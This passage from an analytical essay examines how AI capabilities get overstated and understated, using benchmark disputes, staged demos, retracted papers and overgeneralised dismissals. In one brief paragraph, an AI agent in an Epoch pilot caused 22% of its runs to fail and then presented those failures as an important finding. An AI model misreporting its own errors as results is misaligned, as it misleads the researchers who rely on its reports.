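The two sides disagree about how large that benefit is. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These can't both be right for the same set-up. LMArena replies that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this disappears as new votes come in. If the fifty variants were equally good, 11 points would imply an error of about 5 points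 in each score, which is plausible for models with that many votes. LMArena's figure is better supported than the 100-point one, though 11 points still matter in a table where four models are within 17 points of each other. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and LMArena's standing depends on people trusting its scores.

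LMArena adds that testing helps companies find their best model, which is true when the variants really differ. If the real differences are as large as the random error, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

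Private testing was only part of what went wrong with Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta announced that one of the models, Maverick, offered excellent performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025). The score was just below that of Google's best model. Testers then noticed that the ranked version wasn't the one people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When LMArena added the standard version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

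The episode also encouraged counter-hype. Meta had exaggerated a fairly good model, but the fall from near the top to 32nd could make it look worthless. The Decoder notes that the differences between scores were often marginal, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the model 15th of the 101 Epoch tracked at the time.

### Scores that are too low

Models score low when testers do a poor job of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools and computing time. In forecasting, for example, companies wrap ordinary models in a scaffold, a program that guides the model through searching, checking and combining estimates. The forecasting site Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If so, a test of the bare model shows what the best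 systems could do nine months ago.

Safety measures can have the same effect. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company's filters screened for questions on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. These are the subjects that matter most to forecasters of AI risk. The filters refused some test questions and passed others to a weaker model, so the scores understate what someone could do with Fable 5 after getting past the filters.

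Faulty questions limit how high a model can score. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In more than a third, the tests rejected working repairs because they required specific code details, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. If the flawed tasks, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, are impossible for a model that hasn't seen the answers, such a model can't score above 84%. A score of 80.9%, which seems to leave a fifth of the benchmark still to solve, would then be 97% of the achievable maximum.

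The same fault affected FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. If all those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the corrections and the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Both of o3's disputed scores came from the uncorrected problems, so even the 25% may have been a little low for the settings OpenAI used. A related problem arose in 2025, when researchers at Apple counted models as failing some puzzles that have no solution.

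A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to full marks that it can't measure further improvement. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Score gains start to shrink even earlier. A common model of test scores is an S-shaped curve, on which equal steps in skill raise a score from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who plots only the percentages sees gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 points and concludes that progress is running out, although each step in skill was the same size.

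In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes such results as the limit of what these tests can measure. Within months, the same model scored 3% on a harder mathematics test, solving two problems. For that test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 questions raised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had answered by August 2026, and gave each model $300 of computing per problem. Neither mathematics score alone would help anyone predict the next model's ability. Solving even two problems that had defeated mathematicians is also more impressive than a score of 3% sounds.

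A benchmark score can mislead without any exaggeration if people keep citing it after it is out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents finish real freelance jobs to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index first appeared and 16.1% eight months later, in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Yet in November a reader commenting on an Epoch article still gave 2.5% as the best agent's score, about a sixth of the July figure.

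### Benchmark rank and real work

Epoch also compared models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output against the standards it applies to human colleagues (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the October round, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

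Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure because they would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision. It was often missing the hard part. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that a researcher who didn't check would have published.

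*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable scored 17 points higher, a difference that would matter to an employer. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), however, ranked Astra first on GDPx, another new test, which covers 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and finance.

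Some features of Epoch's study lower the models' results. The researchers had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing a task once a model passes it partly guarantees the finding that "none met the standard on any task". The graders, at one small research organisation, were also judging whether a machine could replace them. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how much office work a model can do unaided, but much weaker evidence about how fast that is changing. The dropped chart task suggests it is changing quickly.

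### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on political and economic questions. In 2026, a dispute over whether AI had matched them centred on one benchmark, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which the organisers generate from series such as share prices and temperatures. The other half are "market questions", taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where a crowd has already produced a probability. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the organisers adjust the scores for difficulty.

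In April 2026 the superforecasters were still ahead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, stressed their "commanding lead" on market questions in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. They scored 80.3 on those questions on a 100-point scale, against 75.8 for the nearest AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions.

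The claim of parity rests on a statistical test, which gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur 41% of the time. That is consistent with equal accuracy, but a test with little data can also miss a real difference, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. The Institute listed the old human baseline and the overlapping margins of error among its caveats.

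Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, but those in the study had worked mostly alone and updated little. This is its best argument, since randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. It is less convincing about the questions. The company complained that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were really data questions. It had said something similar in April, when its own forecasters were winning on market questions, but had still called them the category closest to its clients' needs.

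Good Judgment also suspected the AI systems of copying the market price, which the benchmark shows forecasters for each question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, but it was an old model by July 2026, so this was weak evidence about the new leaders. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested the suspicion on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. The organisers' own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while repeating the price would have scored 70.9. Most of the skill that AI systems appeared to show on the market half of ForecastBench therefore came from the crowd. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price, seemed to add anything to it, scoring about 5.7 and 4.7 points more than copying would have.

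Even that is uncertain, because the best of 527 entries will look good partly by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who predicted that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, no entry demonstrably beat the market. Dominus argues that Cassi deserves a separate test because the Institute had named it in advance, but the Institute named it because it already topped the same table.

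AI companies had as much at stake as Good Judgment, but they stood to gain. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post on the AI company Lightning Rod's blog, promoted the result, and the founder of another firm told the blog Astral Codex Ten that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Other contests suggest that humans and AI are close. Metaculus still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of the bots, and in its spring 2026 tournament humans took the first two places and an AI came third.

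The evidence suggests that the best AI systems roughly match superforecasters who work alone and forecast once, but not that they beat them. Nobody has compared AI with teams of superforecasters. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline but settle the larger question of how AI compares with superforecasters only if teams took part. ForecastBench's resolved questions also skew towards short-term events, so even a clear AI win would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare disasters decades away.

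### Which errors change a trend

Forecasters often care more about how fast scores are rising than about today's score. Suppose true performance on a test is 50% and rises 10 points a year, so it will reach 80% in three years. If every published score is 5 points too high, the published trend has the same slope and reaches 80% half a year too soon. The error would be the same for a higher target. But if the inflation starts at zero and grows by 5 points a year, published scores rise 15 points a year and reach 80% after two years. The error then grows with the distance to the target, so 95% would appear to be three years away when it is really four and a half.

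An error that stays the same size mainly affects forecasts of the next year or two, while an error that changes over time distorts forecasts more the further ahead they extend.

| Source of error | Usual direction | Effect on a trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several attempts | Up | Level only, if companies keep making about as many attempts; going from 10 variants to 27 adds just 5 points |
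| Contamination | Up | Steepens the line as answers spread online, with a drop when a new test replaces the old one |
| Extra computing power | Up | Level only if every score uses similar settings |
| Weak elicitation | Down | Level only if testers' methods stay equally far behind; steepens the line when they catch up |
| Faulty questions | Down | Lowers every score by about the same share, then flattens the line near the ceiling |
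| Saturation | Down | Flattens the line |
| Old versions still cited | Down | Level only, if the delay stays constant |

The o3 episode shows how an error in a score becomes an error in the estimated rate of progress. A line from the previous best of 2%, achieved with ordinary settings, to 25% combines a rise in computing power with a rise in ability. A line to 10% would have been about a third as steep. The Remote Labor Index's jump from 2.5% to 16.1% has a similar problem, because the newer models were "paired with stronger agent scaffolding", according to the index's makers, quoted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The old models would probably have made some of the same gain with the new scaffolding. To separate the effect of the scaffolding from that of the models, the testers would have to rerun an old model with the new scaffolding.

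Errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. On SWE-bench Verified, contamination raised scores while flawed tasks lowered them, and a forecaster who saw only the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% couldn't tell how much each had affected it.

A change in a benchmark's scale can make performance appear to change on a chart when it hasn't. The superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made their forecasts two years earlier and never changed them. Dominus traced the fall to the formula that converts raw results into the 100-point scale, which depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions. The pool had become harder.

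## Demonstrations and results that were withdrawn or corrected

Filmed demonstrations and surprising research results are harder to check than benchmark scores. When someone corrects one, forecasters have to decide how far to revise their estimates. They can revise too little and keep some of the hype, or fall into counter-hype by treating one bad claim as proof that the ability is far away.

### Three product videos

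In October 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters and parking itself. According to the caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, later testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that Tesla had mapped the route in three dimensions beforehand, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that one car had hit a fence when Tesla tried to show that it could park itself. The Reuters story *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, published by KSL, made the testimony public in January 2023.

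*The New York Times* had reported the mapping and the crash in 2021, but from anonymous sources. Confirmation on the record came more than six years after the video's release, when it was still on Tesla's website. *Top Tesla engineer confesses he staged an inaccurate self-driving video* (Hetzner, 2023) describes how the video launched sales of a "full self-driving" option, which cost as little as $3,000 at first and $15,000 by 2023. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system". The video was some evidence for that, since it showed what a prototype could do on one prepared road with a driver ready to step in, but it was very weak evidence about the cars customers could buy.

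Google's video of its new Gemini model, released on 6 December 2023, misled viewers even though the answers in it were genuine. BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* explains that Google had typed the questions and given the model still images. In the video, the model seemed to watch someone's actions and chat with them in real time about objects on a table. In one scene, the model identifies a rubber duck's material after the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak, which Google had described in a written prompt. In another, the model seems to invent a geography game, but Google had written the rules and supplied examples of a right and a wrong guess.

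Google issued a correction the same day in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog that included the prompts behind the video. For a trick with a ball under three cups, Google had first shown the model two worked examples of how to record a swap, and Chen admitted that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused the model. The video had 1.6 million views, but probably few of its viewers read the post. Five days later, Fortune (2023) quoted Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, saying that the video was "completely real". That was true of the answers, but not of the conversation that viewers thought they were watching.

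Google removed the video from search results in September 2024 after an inquiry by an advertising watchdog, which did not rule on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). The model could interpret pictures and follow written rules, but live conversation about a camera feed did not come to Android phones until April 2025, 16 months after the video, according to Google's *Explore a world of possibilities with new camera and screen-sharing capabilities* (2025).

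The third video came from Cognition, a start-up that introduced a coding agent called Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) wrote that the company had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, "and it could do those too!" About a month later, the host of a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs compared the video with the job advertisement. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client had asked for instructions on running a piece of software on a rented Amazon server, but Cognition had given Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, so Devin did a different job. One of the errors it fixed was in a file it had written itself. Devin took many hours, while the YouTuber did the job the client wanted in about 30 minutes.

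The same announcement contained much better evidence. Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems it tried from SWE-bench, the parent of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, against 1.96% for the previous best system. This was a sevenfold improvement, but Devin still failed about six times in seven. In January 2025, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI described a month of trials in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. Devin succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks (15%) and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. With so few tasks, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 5% and 36%, so the close match with the benchmark is partly luck. Still, a forecaster who relied on the benchmark score instead of the video would have had roughly the right expectations.

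Devin then improved, and its users learned to manage it. An engineer at Liquid AI who had called it disappointing kept the subscription after learning to expect it to do 30–50% of a job, according to *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025). Cognition reported in *More Devins in More Places* (2026) that, by May 2026, its annualised revenue was $492 million and Devin accounted for 89% of the code its own engineers committed.

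### Two results about new materials

Research papers can mislead in the same way, and they carry more authority with forecasters. In December 2023, two widely publicized papers in *Nature* claimed that AI had discovered over 2.2 million new materials and that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of them. Other scientists soon checked both claims. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* quotes their finding that most of the 41 were "misidentified, and the rest were already known". Of 250 compounds checked from the larger collection, most were junk.

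If the checkers drew their sample of 250 at random from the collection of 2.2 million, the margin of error is at most about six percentage points, however large the collection is. The software could still propose huge numbers of candidates, and the robot could still carry out recipes. The mistake was counting these candidates as discoveries, which overstated AI's contribution to science by an unknown but probably very large factor.

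The next result was discredited entirely. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a company that gave an AI tool to more than 1,000 researchers. It reported that the tool led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic", according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*.

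An MIT doctoral student's paper on AI's productivity benefits had warning signs. In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a physicist who works on computational materials science asks why a company would run a huge experiment for years and then hand the data to a student who hadn't started his doctorate when it began. Nearly every measure also gave a clean, statistically significant result, which is rare in real data. In January 2025, a computer scientist who knew materials science took such concerns to the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, according to TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. MIT began a confidential review in early February. On 16 May, it announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing what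 the review found.

The paper gained influence while MIT was reviewing it privately. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report of 27 March 2025 and a European Central Bank text of 1 April among the documents that cited it. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours also cited it in March, in its case that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. Acemoglu and Autor said they went public because the paper was affecting "projections about the effects of AI on science". Universities have good reasons to investigate students confidentially, but a notice in February that the data were under review would have warned all three organisations.

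### How long corrections take and whom they reach

The delay before a correction depended largely on whether outsiders had the means to check the claim.

| Claim | Made | First public correction | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's self-driving video | October 2016 | 2021, from anonymous sources | No; only staff had seen the test runs |
| Google's Gemini video | 6 December 2023 | The same day, by Google | Only with Google's post |
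| AI-discovered materials | December 2023 | Soon afterwards | Yes |
| Devin's Upwork job | 12 March 2024 | About a month later | Yes; the job advertisement was visible |
| AI tool for 1,000 researchers | November 2024 | May 2025 | Only in part; the data were private |
| GPT-5 and the Erdős problems | October 2025 | Within days | Yes; the solutions were in print |

Waiting a month before acting on an easily checked claim does a forecaster little harm and avoids many of the worst errors. Waiting helps much less when the evidence is private, because a false claim can go uncorrected for years if nobody can test it. Known correction delays also probably understate the usual delay, since they leave out false claims that nobody has corrected yet. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* describes about 650 papers across 30 fields affected by leakage, an error that lets a model see information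 about the answers during training, and adds that journals almost never retract faulty papers.

Even a prompt correction may not reach the people who believed the claim. According to a figure in the same essay, only 3% of the articles that cite a study after it fails to replicate also cite the failed replication. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, but readers of the other 97% don't learn that the result is disputed. Citations can also remain after a formal retraction. Springer Nature retracted a study on the benefits of ChatGPT in education in April 2026, almost a year after publishing it. *Integrity Breach*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, counts 504 citations of the study, including 262 in Springer Nature's own journals that remained in place after the retraction.

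AI research assistants can spread retracted results further. MIT Technology Review asked the makers of several such tools about retracted papers. One had recently added better retraction data, and another acknowledged that its tool didn't detect retracted papers automatically. A forecaster who asks an assistant for evidence should therefore check whether any paper that matters to the answer has been withdrawn or corrected.

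Researchers can use citations to study authors, but not the audience of a video or a social media post. To find out whether a correction reached that audience, they would need to survey the same viewers twice, and no one seems to have done this for any of these demonstrations.

### The Erdős problems and the mathematics of 2026

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, forecast great AI progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

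Marcus was one of many who thought Schmidt was wrong. The public version of o3 had recently solved about a tenth of the FrontierMath problems, which all have known answers, and finding an answer nobody knows is a different task. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of the most famous kind by the end of 2027. Most AI researchers expected this to take decades. These were good reasons to call Schmidt's forecast unlikely, but "pure fantasy" ruled out even Todd's 7% chance, so it counts as counter-hype regardless of what happened next.

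On the weekend of 18 October 2025, OpenAI staff overstated GPT-5's results in mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of the hundreds of questions left behind by Paul Erdős are still open. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew in three steps. After a fairly modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

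Sellke's wording was accurate and Weil's was not, because "listed as open" meant only that Bloom, who keeps the list, didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported on 20 October that Bloom had called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post. The search was still useful to mathematicians, because it found ten solutions, scattered across the literature, that Bloom had missed.

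Less than a year later, AI was solving problems that nobody had solved before. In September 2026 it appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, and formal validation of the solution could take several years. According to Todd, OpenAI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems by 7 October. GPT-6 Astra's two successes on FrontierMath Erdős also meant that an OpenAI model really had solved previously unsolved Erdős problems.

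Weil's post was still wrong, because GPT-5 hadn't done what he claimed. But anyone who concluded from the embarrassment that AI was nowhere near original mathematics was proved wrong within a year.

### Does belief rise too far and then fall too far?

These episodes suggest that belief rises too far when a claim is made and then falls too far when it is retracted. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of solving a major open problem within a year, which is odds of 1 to 4. If Weil's post were true, it would be strong evidence, say five times as likely if the ability is near as if it is not, and the odds would rise to 5 to 4, or 56%. After Bloom's correction, the evidence shows only that GPT-5 is good at finding papers, which might justify a factor of 1.2. The odds should then be 1.2 to 4, or 23%, slightly above the original 20%.

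A forecaster who instead drops to 5% has gone much too far. That drop would be right if the deleted post were nearly five times as likely when the ability is far away as when it is near, but the post showed only that one executive hadn't checked what "open" meant.

Sometimes a retraction justifies a lower estimate than the one held before the demonstration. If a company repeatedly fails to film a system doing a task and then stages the result, the failures are evidence that the system couldn't do the task at the time. Elluswamy's testimony was a good reason to lower an estimate of what Tesla's cars could do in 2016, but it was much weaker evidence about their abilities in 2026.

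There is evidence that people accepted the original claims too readily. Tesla used the video to sell its software, and public bodies cited the disowned MIT paper. But buying a product or citing a paper doesn't show how much anyone's probability estimates changed, and some buyers may have known they were gambling.

Evidence for the second stage comes mostly from commentators. Four months after the Gemini video, Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo* described what the video had shown as "still nowhere close to reality". That was a fair description of the product, but within a year Google's phone app offered live conversation about a camera feed. The headline of Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* also called the video "not the future of AI", but the way a video was edited isn't evidence for that. After the Erdős episode, Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough'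 Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". She also said that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own, although Weil, not the model, had presented them as new.

Other commentators were more measured. The BBC called Google's model impressive regardless of the editing, and 80 Level predicted that Devin would soon show more. The physicist who wrote about the MIT paper told readers to treat it as containing no information and to undo any change of mind it had caused, which is the right correction. One commenter still found the claimed effect plausible because companies in the field had reported for years that machine learning cut the number of experiments by 50–70%. Those figures come from sellers, but they are separate evidence, and the commenter didn't discard them along with the paper.

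The timing in mathematics also counts against the two-stage effect as an explanation for that dismissal. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast a fantasy three months before the Erdős mistake, so he can't have been overreacting to it. Low forecasts for mathematics came even earlier. Todd blames his own on two other errors, which were doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue and treating a benchmark rise from 2% to 4% as tiny when the score had doubled.

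For the public as a whole, the fall is plausible but unproven. To test it properly, researchers would need to ask the same people for a probability before a claim, after it and after the correction. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring forecasting survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025, could do this if one of its rounds took place just before the next false announcement.

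Correcting an error doesn't always make a forecast more accurate. Todd's 80,000 Hours article making the case for artificial general intelligence by 2030 cited the disowned MIT paper. By his count, about three of the article's projections for the end of 2026 were on track and three or four were too slow. If the worthless paper influenced those numbers, it probably pushed them closer to the truth. Todd would still have been right to remove it, but the forecast would then have needed better evidence of faster progress to replace it.

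## Dismissals that went beyond their evidence

Most of the results that commentators have used to dismiss AI were genuine. Researchers tested particular models on particular tasks and usually stated the limits of their findings. Other people, and sometimes the researchers themselves, then drew conclusions about AI as a whole. Nobody retracts a sound study because readers overgeneralized from it, so these conclusions can outlast a false claim.

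### A wall in 2022

On 10 March 2022 Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, trains large networks to learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Marcus pointed to absurd mistakes by the language model GPT-3. Given a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, GPT-3 generated a continuation in which the drinker was dead. He also described a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, where a rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1, and cited research from DeepMind and Google suggesting that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.

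The body of Marcus's essay is more careful than his later verdict on Eric Schmidt's mathematics forecast. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", meaning that bigger models and more data might soon bring smaller gains. He added that the trends companies relied on were only observations and might not last. These points were fair, but the headline left out the "may", and a few weaknesses in the models of early 2022 couldn't show that the whole technique had reached its limit.

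GPT-4 came out a year later and was a significant advance over GPT-3. Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't produce artificial general intelligence. GPT-4 doesn't refute that narrower claim, but few readers would have understood the headline that way.

His complaint about unreliability held up well, and his proposed remedy held up in part. He wanted systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software uses, and today's AI agents routinely write and run ordinary programs. But the networks inside them also kept improving, which is hard to reconcile with a wall in 2022.

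### Puzzles with too many moves

In June 2025, Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five discs take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

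The models had to list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models' success rates began to collapse at seven or eight, even when the researchers supplied the method. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning. They still titled the paper "The Illusion of Thinking" and concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

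Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by the AI model Claude Opus, found two faults in the tests. One puzzle asked the models to get pairs of actors and agents across a river by boat. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had counted the models as failing. The other fault was a limit on answers of 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes about 10 tokens, so twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit.

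Apple's researchers removed both sets of impossible puzzles, and most of their result survived. An eight-disc Tower of Hanoi solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Lawsen conceded that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggested that models chose to cut their answers short. Models do sometimes do this, but it doesn't explain why they made wrong moves.

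The length of the list explains more. Suppose a model gets each move wrong one time in 200, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will correctly complete 31 moves 86% of the time, 255 moves 28% of the time and 1,023 moves 0.6% of the time. On a chart, that looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the error rate never changed. But length can't be the whole explanation either, because the models also failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves.

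Lawsen then asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such solutions are probably in the training data, so a correct program may show memory instead of reasoning. That is a good objection if the question is how models reason, but it matters less to a forecaster, because anyone using AI for a real task would let it write the program.

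The evidence did show that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in writing. Later models nevertheless solved open problems in mathematics.

### Sixteen programmers

The most carefully designed of these studies came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

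For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. Afterward, they believed they had needed 80, but they had actually needed 119. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted 61 and 62 minutes, respectively. The margin of error ran from 102 to 139 minutes, so the data only just ruled out no effect but easily ruled out the gains that the programmers and specialists had expected.

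Becker and colleagues wrote that the result didn't mean AI was useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help in this one. In a post about presenting the study, METR (2025) said its staff had considered leading with the programmers' misjudgement, the sturdier finding and the one less likely to mislead. They decided that playing down the slowdown because they personally expected rapid progress would also distort the evidence. Instead, they put as many of the study's limits as they could into the title and subtitle of the main chart.

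Readers nonetheless generalised from the result. An article in Fortune linked it to the idea that AI may offer diminishing returns to skilled workers. A year later, on 24 July 2026, Sina still ran the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which roughly means that AI coding makes developers 19% less efficient. By then the tools in the trial were about 15 months old, long enough for AI's time horizon to more than quadruple at a seven-month doubling time.

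METR had already tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported data from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Programmers | Tools from | Time with AI for a 100-minute task | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | 119 minutes | 102 to 139 |
| 10 of the original group | Late 2025 | 82 minutes | 62 to 109 |
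| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | 96 minutes | 85 to 109 |

These later figures probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. If AI shortened 60% of a programmer's equally long tasks by 5% and the rest by 50%, the average saving would be 23%, but a programmer who submitted only the first group would show a saving of 5%.

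METR called its data "very weak evidence" about the size of the improvement since early 2025, but that caution got lost too. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts announcing that METR had now found an 18% boost, although the margin of error included a slowdown. Other people missed the update. Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls seeing the original study "all over the place" but coming across the February update only later.

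### Ninety-five per cent

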